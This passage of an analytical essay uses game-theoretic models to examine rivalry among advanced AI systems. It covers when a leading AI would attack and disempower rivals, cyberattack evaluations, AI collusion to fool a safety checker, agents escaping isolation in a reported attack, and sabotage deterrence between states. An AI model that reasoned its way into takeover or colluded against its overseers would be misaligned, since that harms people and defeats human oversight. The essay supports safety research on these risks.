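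These answers are extreme partly because the standard deviations are so small. Nobody could predict the lag between two AI projects to within a few days. If the standard deviations for lag and attack time were 10 instead of 3, the leader's chance in the second case would be about 20%.

The other way to estimate the leader's chance of winning requires only a guess about which of the three times is longest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack. This person might give a 90% chance that the lag is longest, 2% that defence time is, and 8% that attack time is. The leader is certain to win in the first two cases, so its chance of winning is at least 92%. In the remaining 8%, the result depends on whether lag and defence time add up to more than attack time.

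The 0.92 illustrates the method and is not a forecast, though Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally argue that the leader's chance is high.

### Would a leader that could win choose to attack?

So far the leader attacks automatically. Now let V be the value it puts on attacking and winning, F the value of attacking and failing, and N the value of not attacking. If its chance of success is P, attacking is worth PV + (1 − P)F. This is more than N if

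P > (N − F)/(V − F).

Suppose success is worth 100 to the leader (V) and holding back is worth 60 (N). If failure is worth 0, the leader attacks only if its chance of success is above 0.6. If failure is worth 50, a chance above 0.2 is enough, and if failure is no worse than holding back, any chance is.

A failed attack might end the leader's trade with the others or provoke them into striking back. Holding back is also risky, since a rival might later overtake the leader and attack it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect a successful attack to be worth far more to the leader than not attacking, and not attacking to be worth somewhat more than a failed attack. They conclude that a leader would almost always attack unless failure brought a substantial penalty.

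That conclusion depends on what the leader wants. A leader with a 92% chance of success would hold back if it valued success at 100, sharing the world at 95, and failure at 0. Some of the agents in Anthropic's experiment with three rival programmers seem to have had values more like this, since they won by force and then gave the others their access back, though they gave up very little by doing so.

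The follower's choice is simpler. Preparing a defence takes some effort, but without one the follower could lose everything, so it should prepare one even if there is only a small chance of finishing in time.

### More rivals to beat

A leader that wants to rule alone has to beat every rival. If it beats each one independently with probability 0.92, its chance of beating all of them shrinks as their number grows:

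| Rivals | Chance of beating all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 7 | 56% |
| 20 | 19% |

With a threshold of 0.6, the leader attacks six rivals but not seven, so adding a seventh protects them all. With a threshold of 0.2, it takes 20 rivals to deter the leader. The real effect of an extra rival could be larger, because the leader would also have to divide its resources among more attacks, and each would take longer.

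However, this calculation treats beating six rivals out of seven as no better than beating none. A leader that attacked seven rivals would beat more than six on average, and it might accept facing one survivor. If so, F is much higher than 0 and the seventh rival does very little to deter an attack.

Shared software is a more serious problem because it makes the defenders' failures correlated. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the leader finds a flaw shared by all its rivals and beats them all. Otherwise, it beats each independently with probability 0.6. Its chance against any single rival is still 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, but its chance against all seven is now 81% instead of 56%. With a threshold of 0.6, no number of rivals would deter it, because its chance never falls below 80%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accordingly expect a more varied population of AI systems to be harder for one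 attacker to defeat.

### Not knowing who is ahead

Companies keep their best models secret, so a system may not know whether it is the leader. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that this uncertainty favours defence, because a system that might be behind is less likely to succeed if it attacks and more likely to be attacked itself.

In one of their examples, two systems are six months apart, and one of them thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. Suppose both think this, and that attack and defence each take only days. The leader's attack then always beats the follower, but the follower's attack never beats a leader that defends. Let winning be worth 100, surviving in peace 60, and failing or being eliminated 0. This table gives the expected value of each choice for one of the two systems.

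| | Rival defends | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 50 | 50 |
| **Defend** | 60 | 30 |

A system that knew it was ahead would attack and get a payoff of 100. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead does better by defending, provided that its rival defends too. But it is also an equilibrium for both to attack, because when its rival attacks, defending saves a system only if it is ahead, and in that case attacking would have won outright.

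If a failed attack is worth 50 instead of 0, the 50 in the top left cell becomes 75. Each system then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both attack and expect 50, when they would have had 60 if both had defended, so this is the ticket game again. Not knowing who leads therefore prevents attacks only if a failed attack leaves the attacker much worse off and each side expects the other to defend.

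### Is attack easier than defence in cyberspace?

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with defending, for a given effort by each side. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use cyberattacks as their main example of how AI systems might fight, and cite research finding that attackers have the advantage in these, at least when both sides invest little.

The advantage may not last as investment grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a search for software flaws. An attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender does not. If a system has N flaws, the attacker finds a of them at random and the defender finds d, the attacker can expect to have

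a × (N − d)/N

usable flaws. The table shows what happens with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard. The last column follows from the same assumptions.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws the attacker expects | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

More searching for flaws helps the attacker at first, because the two sides rarely find the same ones, but it later helps the defender, because few flaws are left that only the attacker knows. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern for ground invasions, where a large enough defending army leaves no gaps in its line. They think missile defence is different, because attackers keep gaining as both sides add missiles and interceptors. If each interceptor stops 90% of missiles and each side fires one per target, one missile in ten gets through, however many are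 fired.

The last column is less encouraging for defenders than the middle one. If one flaw is enough to get in, a defender that has found nine flaws out of ten is no safer than one that has found only one, when each faces an attacker as capable as itself. A defender is protected only if it has found nearly all the flaws. Many real attacks need several flaws in combination, which makes defense easier.

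The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. The defender benefits if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest might happen with highly optimised tools. Anthropic's search for security flaws gives some support for this, since the group also found more than half of the flaws that the lone agents found. So two rivals that run the same AI model might share more weaknesses but also be better at finding the ones an attacker would use.

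### How fast can AI attack?

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published results for OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). As recently as April, the institute had reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

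In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power. A three-month lag is about 400 times as long. If an attack on a real rival were anywhere near as fast, the lag alone would give the leader time to attack before its rivals could defend.

But the test was much easier than attacking a rival AI company. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and an error in the setup gave the models a head start. Nothing on the network adapted to the attack or countered it, so the test did not measure how quickly a rival could defend itself. Compromising one network also falls far short of permanently disempowering its owner.

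The test also doesn't measure the lag between companies, because all the models came from OpenAI. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that models anyone can download were six to ten months behind the best models in cyber capabilities. A later evaluation found a smaller gap, but the institute cautioned that downloadable models might not match the best models' most recent jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that even one generation of models can make a large difference.

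### The PHP emergency

Defenders did better in an October 2026 case involving two flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. The flaws were more than a decade old (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). Researchers had found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026, another team used AI to show that attackers could exploit them, and told the foundation that maintains PHP. So a defender can find a flaw and still leave it open, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model doesn't account for.

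The foundation released fixes on October 21, four days after attackers made their first attempts. Mass activity began soon after the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By October 22 there had been millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Some attempts later succeeded, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes no mass attacks. By the end of the month, Whittaker judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

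It is hard to tell how much of this was due to a fast defence. The flaws were harder to exploit than expected, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the security industry overreacted. Defending was also disruptive, since some Japanese banks went offline. Many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP, so they may have remained exposed after the fixes came out.

The most important difference from the model is that the team that first worked out how to exploit the flaws wanted them fixed, so the defenders had a head start. A power-seeking AI that made the same discovery would have kept it secret. Because the software was shared, two flaws put most of the web at risk, but everyone could also use the same fixes.

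### What the model leaves out

In the model, the follower begins its defence only after its own takeoff, but real companies already employ security teams and can use today's AI to find and fix flaws. Suppose the follower takes off 90 days after the leader, an attack takes 10 days and a defence takes 5. The leader wins because its attack comes 85 days before the defence is ready. If the follower's engineers had started the same work more than 85 days earlier, the defence would have been ready in time.

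The model also defines an attack as one that permanently disempowers its victim. A rival that had hidden a copy of itself and still owned its chips would be set back only weeks or months, and might return with better defences and new allies. The leader could attack again, but repeated attacks would be hard to hide and would make its intentions clear to other rivals.

The race also leaves out people. A leader that disabled every rival AI would still depend on data centres and power stations that people could shut down. If people had a 35% chance of stopping the leader, its chance of success against a single rival would fall from 92% to just under 60%. That would deter a leader that attacks only when its chance of success is at least 60%. People might be too slow to stop an attack that takes five hours, but they would have much longer to prevent the attacker from consolidating its power. Kirk-Giannini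 and Goldstein think their model is not suited to a conflict between AI and humanity, which they expect would look more like a conventional war.

They also assume that the two systems can't settle the matter by bargaining, and defend this with Fearon's two explanations for war: private information and the commitment problem. The assumption would fail if AI agents could make binding promises, or if the leader gained so much from trade that it preferred to leave the follower alone.

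Finally, in the model, a losing follower can't retaliate against the leader. If it could, as states with nuclear weapons can, winning would be worth less. With N at 60 and F at 0, retaliation that cut V from 100 to 65 would raise the threshold for attacking from a 60% chance of winning to just over 92%. If retaliation cut V below 60, the leader would hold back even if it were certain to win.

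## Would a balance among AI systems protect people?

If the leading AI system holds back, or its rivals finish their defences in time, several systems survive and the balance lasts, but this may do nothing to protect people. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria stayed roughly in balance partly by dividing Poland among themselves, until no Polish state was left. People could end up in Poland's position if AI systems kept their balance by dividing people's resources among themselves.

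Peaceful bargaining with AI systems might not protect people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. For people facing much stronger AI systems, that could be less than they had before AI existed. They might then willingly accept a deal that leaves them worse off than if they had never built AI.

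### A tenth of the systems on people's side

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that many AI systems would be safer for people than one. In their thought experiment, each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If a single system ruled, there would be only a 10% chance that it was aligned. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would be aligned and could advocate for people. Even without many advocates, people might have some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

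Adding AI systems raises the chance that at least one is aligned only if alignment varies from system to system. If each of 20 systems independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If all 20 come from one training method that has a 10% chance of working, the chance is still 10%.

The advocates also need enough power to affect the outcome. Suppose that they act as one and hold 10 of 100 units of power, and that any coalition with more than half can win.

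- **45, 45 and 10.** Neither large system can win alone, but either can win with the aligned one's help. That makes the aligned system an essential actor, and it can ask for good treatment of people as the price of its support.
- **35, 30, 25 and 10.** Any two of the larger systems can win without the aligned one, and none of them can win with only its help. Nobody needs its support, and the others can take its 10 units without endangering one another.

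Even in the first case, the aligned system isn't entirely safe. The two large systems could remove it together, and because they are exactly equal, neither could then turn on the other. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the aligned system fares better if the large systems have strengths of 46 and 44. The system with 44 would refuse to join the attack because it would be removed next.

The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose the 10 units in the second case belong to people, and the three AI systems used to be a third as strong. People and the strongest system together then had almost 22 of the 40 total units, which was a majority, so people were essential. People still have 10 units, but the AI systems have tripled in strength and no longer need them as allies.

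### Second chances

Another argument for having many systems applies even if the aligned ones don't hold the deciding vote. If one AI system will rule forever, people get only one attempt to align it. Beren points out that with many systems, people can try to do better on the second and third if the first is flawed. Beren thinks researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align GPT-4 without having seen it or anything like it, but a few years of trial and error with earlier systems produced methods that worked reasonably well.

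Beren also argues that the other systems could restrain a rogue AI, much as societies restrain criminals, if enough of them are aligned and attack isn't much easier than defence. Saklakov conjectures that a single AI with an incentive to seize power could destabilise the whole group. The two views are compatible, because a group might restrain a rogue AI if Beren's conditions hold and collapse if they don't.

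Trial and error only helps if people can still replace the systems that fail. A flawed system that already holds a large share of power might resist, and its allies might protect it because they need it against a rival. Beren notes that the same obstacles that stop a misaligned system from taking over would also stop an aligned one from removing its misaligned rivals. So people would probably get most of their chances to correct mistakes early, while AI systems are still weak enough to replace.

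### Rivals that report one another

The science fiction writer David Brin wants AI systems to police each other. In his WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that only competition with each other has ever restrained the powerful, as when lawyers face other lawyers in court. He expects that AI systems will soon act too fast for people to follow, so other AI systems will have to catch the ones that cheat.

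Such a balance requires AI systems that others can tell apart. Under Brin's proposal, each highly capable AI would have a registered name and keep a small core of itself on a specific piece of hardware. Customers and rival AIs could check that core and refuse to deal with any system that lacked one. Systems of roughly equal strength would compete for rewards, such as extra memory or processing power, by exposing one another's bad behaviour. In *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is*, Brin (2026) endorses a summary of his book that adds formal contests, modelled on courts and scientific peer review, to test AI systems' claims.

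Reporting makes the aligned tenth much more useful, because an informant doesn't need to be strong. Suppose a plot by 20 systems fails if any of them reports it, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting. The chance that none of them does is only 12%. A system with 10 units out of 100 could therefore protect people even when no coalition needs it. But the plotters may leave out any system they distrust, and a warning is useless if the people who receive it can no longer act.

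Rewards could also tempt unaligned systems to report a planned takeover. If a takeover would give each of 20 systems 5% of everything and has an even chance of success, taking part is worth 2.5% to each. People could offer more than that, since they would only have to reward the first informant. However, the informant would have to trust them to keep their promise and to stay in control long enough to do so.

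Brin acknowledges that he doesn't know whether his plan would work. In his historical examples, human elites competed for ordinary people as voters, workers and customers, and AI may end that competition. Mohseni cites an argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that states and economies have served people partly because they relied on human work and thought. AI systems that needed neither might hold one another to account only for harm to other AI systems.

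### Twenty superintelligences and humanity

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that have different goals. He thinks the obvious equilibrium is for the 20 to cooperate with each other but not with people. They could bargain by reasoning about one another's code, which people can't do reliably. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* adds that the AI systems needn't be hostile for this to happen, because people can't take part in the negotiations.

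Yudkowsky gives an example of how this could defeat a safety check. People ask one AI to design tiny machines and another to look for dangers in the design. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's goal is to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its design through. If the checker can verify that commitment, both do better by deceiving people than by exposing each other.

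People could try to make a deal with an AI while they can still shut it down. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that this would fail because the AI probably wouldn't value honesty for its own sake, and people couldn't punish a superintelligence that broke its word. Rival superintelligences might be able to punish one another, which would give them a reason to keep promises to each other that they wouldn't have for promises to people.

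The engineer Eric Drexler replies in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion isn't automatic, even among superintelligent systems. It depends on conditions that designers can influence:

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plan that works even if some refuse | A plan that fails if anyone refuses |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
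| Free communication | Narrow, controlled channels |
| Repeated choices that others can see | Single choices that others can't see |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | No shared knowledge of the situation |

Drexler thinks good engineering already favours the right-hand column. Developers who want reliable answers have reason to use several different systems, add critics that look for mistakes, and give each system only the information its task requires. In the staples example, a third checker with other goals might expose the design unless the designer struck a deal with it too.

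The Hugging Face attack shows how hard it can be to maintain the conditions in that column. OpenAI's agents got around their isolation, most of the attackers shared a model, and the attack didn't need every agent to join. The large number of agents didn't prevent collusion when most of the other conditions favoured it. This is a failure of Drexler's safeguards in practice more than a counterexample to his argument, which calls for diverse systems and controlled communication.

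Drexler's argument also concerns AI systems that answer questions and carry out limited tasks for people. Independent powers in a balance would watch one another, negotiate and interact repeatedly, which puts them largely in the left-hand column. His argument therefore gives people a good reason to divide work among different AI systems, but little reason to trust a balance among systems that have escaped human control.

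Yudkowsky's bargaining methods could also help AI systems that are aligned with people. If AI systems can verify each other's goals, the aligned ones can find one another and act together. Beren suggests that rivals in a stalemate might agree to share the universe in proportion to their power. Aligned systems with a tenth of the power could then secure a tenth of the universe for people, which might be far more than people have now. But suppose four systems hold 35, 30, 25 and 10 percent of the power, and only the smallest is aligned. The other three would have no reason to offer it a share unless they would lose more by removing it than by giving up that share.

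### War among the systems

People could also suffer in a conflict that has nothing to do with them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity might become a "civilian casualty" of long wars among AI systems, even if many of the systems were aligned. They accept that frequent conflict could make a single ruler the safer choice, since people would then face the danger only once.

How long rival AI systems would protect people better than a single AI ruler depends heavily on how likely war is. Suppose a single ruler has a 10% chance of being aligned, in which case it keeps people safe forever, and otherwise it kills them all. Rivals would treat people well, but each year there is a 2% chance of a war that kills everyone. People's chance of still being alive is higher with the rivals for about 114 years, and lower after that. If the yearly risk is only 0.1%, the rivals are the better choice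 for about 2,300 years.

These numbers rest on the optimistic assumption that people are safe whenever the systems are at peace. But if the danger were greatest in the first decades and the rivals then settled into a lasting peace, people could do much better than the yearly figure suggests.

### Does competition wear away concern for people?

Even in peacetime, AI systems that spend resources on people may fall behind those that don't. The production web is one story of how this could happen. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a similar danger, in which states and the AI systems they build lose influence to rivals that put power first. This could lead to catastrophe even if the systems are aligned.

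Mohseni models this as natural selection. If AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only as long as someone reliably penalises the misaligned ones. Suppose a tenth of all systems ignore people's interests and therefore grow 5% faster each round. Without penalties, they make up half the population after 45 rounds. If each misaligned system caught loses 20% of its resources, monitors have to catch about 24% of them every round to stop the misaligned share from growing. The monitors could be developers that withdraw bad models, customers that leave, or rival AIs of the kind Brin proposes.

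Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, counters that competition created human kindness. Groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't, and anger at cheats helped sustain cooperation. Fierce competition also doesn't always make competitors alike. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced the rest, partly because the more common a species becomes, the more others gain from countering it.

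Beren lists conditions under which cooperative values tend to evolve, including roughly equal power, dealings that benefit both sides, and a memory of who cheated. It also helps if agents can't calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, because they then rely on general rules such as "don't steal". Advanced AI systems might be able to calculate this, or might merge instead of learning to cooperate.

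If AI systems met these conditions, they would have good reason to treat each other well. People would still fail the first condition, because they would have far less power than the AI systems. Humans similarly evolved to cooperate with one another but still farm other animals for food. Concern for people could survive competition as part of a wider habit of keeping promises or respecting property, but Beren's argument doesn't show that it would.

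### What AI systems still need from people

People are better protected if AI systems would lose something by harming them. In Mohseni's model, suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands, so that people need only a fifth of all resources to live as well as before. If AI systems could produce only half as much without people's help, they would be better off giving people up to half of all resources than losing that help. If they could produce 85% as much, they would give up at most 15%, and people would be worse off than before AI. If they needed no help, people would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what AI could produce, or rely on the AI to care about them.

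This part of the model treats all AI systems as one party, so it leaves out anything people could gain from rivalry among them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) argues that rivalry could protect people even if no system cared about them. An AI that took too much would drive people to a rival and lose their future output. If people lose a tenth of their output by moving, an AI can take at most ten percentage points more than the least greedy rival. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people can't punish the AI, can't leave, and face an AI that cares little about the future.

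Those restraints disappear if human output isn't worth having. Rivals could also agree not to compete for people, much as Anthropic's simulated sellers agreed on minimum prices. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that they gain more from trade with people than from conflict. But Mohseni notes that their proposal excludes the most capable systems, which may not need anything from people.

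According to Mohseni's summary, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. This seems right if the AI and people need different things, but if both need the same land and energy, an indifferent AI could still leave people without enough to live on.

### Facts that would favour each side

Some of this disagreement is about evidence that researchers could collect before AI systems become independent powers.

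| What to find out | Would favour relying on a balance | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do different developers' systems share alignment failures? | Their failures are mostly unrelated | The same failures appear in nearly all of them |
| Do AI systems report one another to people? | Some report even when silence pays better | Nearly all stay silent |
| Does diversity prevent collusion? | Mixed groups collude far less than copies | Mixed groups collude about as easily |
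| How often would rival systems fight? | Defence is easy and disputes end in deals | Attack is easy and disputes escalate |
| Can AI run its own supply chain? | Chips and power still depend on human work | Robots can build and maintain everything |

The evidence so far on whether agents will report one another is discouraging. METR found no agent that alerted a person to the Hugging Face attack, but nobody had promised the agents a reward for doing so. A fairer test of Brin's idea would offer agents running on different models a real benefit for reporting one another, then check whether they still reported when the other agents offered them more to keep quiet.

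AI systems currently depend on human workers to make chips, build power stations and repair data centres. This protects people, because removing them would soon stop the machines as well. Mohseni expects this protection to end if AI can do all human work and robots can produce computing hardware without help. A practical way to track this protection would be to measure how long a data centre and the factories that supply it could keep running without people.

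## What could prevent such failures or keep a balance in place?

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, sorts groups of agents by how much authority anyone has over the whole group. A bank that runs 30 payment agents can retrain or stop all of them, but nobody can do that to all the agents that meet on the open internet.

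| Setting | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | An insurer's system for processing claims | That organisation |
| Several organisations agree on rules | A marketplace where companies deploy their own agents | Each organisation for its own agents, and all of them through the rules |
| No common authority | Agents that meet on the open internet | Nobody for the whole group |

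At each step down the table, new kinds of failure appear, and preventing them depends more on other people's cooperation.

### Remedies for groups of agents

Using several different models makes correlated failure less likely. In the earlier bank example, 1% of fraudulent payments fooled every copy of one model, so about 1% got past all 30 agents. Suppose the bank instead used three models with unrelated weaknesses, each running ten agents. Only about 0.03% of fraudulent payments would get past at least half the agents. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models may share weaknesses. If half of each model's weaknesses were common to all three, the figure would rise to about 0.5%. The bank should therefore test whether the models fail on the same payments before paying for more of them.

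A speed limit changes what agents gain by misbehaving. If the ticket site accepted only one request per agent per second, flooding it would no longer win the best seats. Once an agent's payoff from flooding while the other waits is no more than 3, it becomes an equilibrium for both to wait.

Short automatic halts may break feedback loops. During the flash crash of 2010, the exchange's software stopped trading in E-Mini contracts for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. This one case is consistent with the idea but doesn't prove it. The halt covered only that market, and some individual shares kept falling and briefly sold for a penny. To contain such failures, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2025 that agents trade inside closed or partly closed markets with built-in audits, reputations and oversight.

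A user could get around a limit per agent by running a hundred agents, so speed limits also require some way to identify who is behind each one. Identity makes the threat of future punishment work too. Suppose ticket agents meet a new partner every week. After an agent floods, all its later partners recognise it with probability r and flood against it. Otherwise it passes for a newcomer and they cooperate. With the same payoffs and patience δ as before, waiting is at least as good as flooding if

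δ(1 + r) ≥ 1.

A patience of 1/2 is enough to give an agent a reason to wait if partners always recognise a cheat, but no amount of patience is enough if they never do. With a patience of 0.9, a chance of recognition of about one in nine is enough, so even a weak reputation system could help a lot, provided that agents can't easily get new names. Reid and colleagues identify standards for agent identity as one of the gaps.

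Clear authority helps when nobody is making decisions, as with the shared computing budget, or when agents have conflicting orders. A company can appoint a lead for its own agents, but rival companies would have to agree on an arbitrator in advance. Authority also makes a group better at whatever it does, including things it should not do. For example, the agent that took charge during the Hugging Face attack sent out hundreds of assignments.

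Developers could find more of these problems before release by testing agents in groups, but they can't test every group. If a group can include several copies of the same model, ten models can form 2,002 groups of five, even before counting differences in their instructions. An eleventh model would add 1,001 more. Testers could concentrate on conditions that have caused trouble before, such as scarce resources, impossible tasks and one member that refuses to compromise. Even a good test gives little evidence of how agents will behave when they later meet unfamiliar agents on the open internet. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents may start to communicate in ways people can't read, which would make it much harder to monitor them after release.

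### Deterrence by sabotage

No authority can order rival states to halt. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang therefore proposed in 2025 that states threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It has four steps:

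1. A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons and dominate them. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. So its rivals have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.
2. They threaten to sabotage the project before it gets that far.
3. If it continues, they escalate from secretly damaging training runs to open cyberattacks, and finally to strikes on data centres.
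4. A state that expects this has less reason to start such a project, and more reason to accept inspections.

The main red line that would trigger sabotage is fully automated AI research, in which a huge number of AIs design their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible today because large data centres are hard to put underground, most AI companies have weak security and the supply chains for AI chips are fragile.

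Why would an AI race need this extra threat, when nuclear rivals already deter each other? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two situations. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the strike. Striking first pays only if victory is worth more than

[I + (1 − π)D]/π.

If I is 10 and D is 100, victory has to be worth more than 120 when π is 0.5, and more than 1,000 when π is 0.1. In an AI race, the losers can't retaliate against a winner that dominates them. Holding back doesn't keep a state safe either, because if the winner loses control of its AI, the disaster also reaches states that held back. Sabotage would create a penalty for racing that doesn't otherwise exist.

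The loss from sabotage has to be large enough to deter a state from racing. Suppose a state values dominance at 100, the present balance at 60 and a sabotaged project at 40. It will race if it thinks its chance of success is above one in three, so sabotage must work at least two times in three to deter it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues object that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged. If both outcomes are worth the same, any chance of success makes racing worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still help, because a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, might choose less dangerous methods and would reveal its intentions.

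MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) also doubts that sabotage would work often enough. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, sabotage slowed US and Chinese AI development, but MIRI's author never saw it stop either side.

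### Unclear lines and early strikes

One objection in Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* is that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack, while AI deterrence does not. MIRI adds that a state could approach automated research in small steps, none of which would clearly justify sabotage. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, whether or not its developer intends this.

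Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require exact red lines. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. States could also make their red lines clearer over time by talking to each other.

So a vague line can still be useful, but rivals may not be able to tell when someone has crossed it. Even METR's reviewers, who had Anthropic's cooperation, couldn't say for sure whether its models had passed the early-warning threshold for automated research, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know much less.

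The proposal is also partly circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade states to accept inspections, but without inspections, a rival may not know when to carry out the threat. MIRI suggests that states might have to threaten unrelated targets to get inspections, which would be far more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. If it took only days or weeks, as MIRI considers possible, there would be too little time to react once the red line was crossed.

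The most worrying objection is that the policy could start the war it aims to prevent. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Each would watch the other for signs of danger, and an ambiguous sign might lead either to act on a false alarm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how this could get worse if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, leaving only the threat of missile strikes.

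Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They see agreed steps of escalation as a way to make early or mistaken attacks less likely. That is a fair answer if states would plan such attacks without MAIM, but it is unclear that they would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them complacent about its dangers but also less likely to start a war over it. A public doctrine of sabotage could persuade them to take superintelligence seriously, and so make war more likely.

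Critics have proposed two alternatives. MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to monitor, but stopping that early would delay many of AI's benefits. Mazarr would have states promise not to attack each other's AI projects, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make their infrastructure harder to destroy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over trying to win or slow the race.

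Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one state can dominate the rest. If that is wrong, resilience may not be enough. Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. Protecting a data centre makes it safer from a nervous rival, but it also gives a state that wants to dominate the others more time to finish its project.

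### Promises built into chips

An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a state is keeping an agreement may also learn its military secrets. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a device that would confirm compliance without revealing those secrets.

The device would seal an AI chip inside a tamper-proof case with a small extra processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could sign statements about the chip's work. By combining statements from many chips, a state could prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing power, without revealing the exact amount. Any attempt to open the case would erase the key used to sign these statements, and might also destroy the chip.

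This would address both of Fearon's explanations for war. Rivals would know more about each other's capabilities, and a state could make a promise it couldn't easily break.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses two kinds of guarantee. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead, for example by limiting training or letting each bloc switch off many of the other's chips. A sovereignty guarantee would let a leading state advance as long as it didn't threaten other states, especially by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Leading states would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee. A state that is falling behind has good reason to insist on a balance-of-power guarantee while it still has bargaining power, because nobody can list in advance every technology that might undermine its deterrent.

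The chips could either report what they do or block forbidden work. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable, because if one state cheats and the others detect it, they can resume their own projects at once. If the chips blocked forbidden work instead, a state that secretly found a way around the restrictions could pull ahead while everyone else's chips still enforced them.

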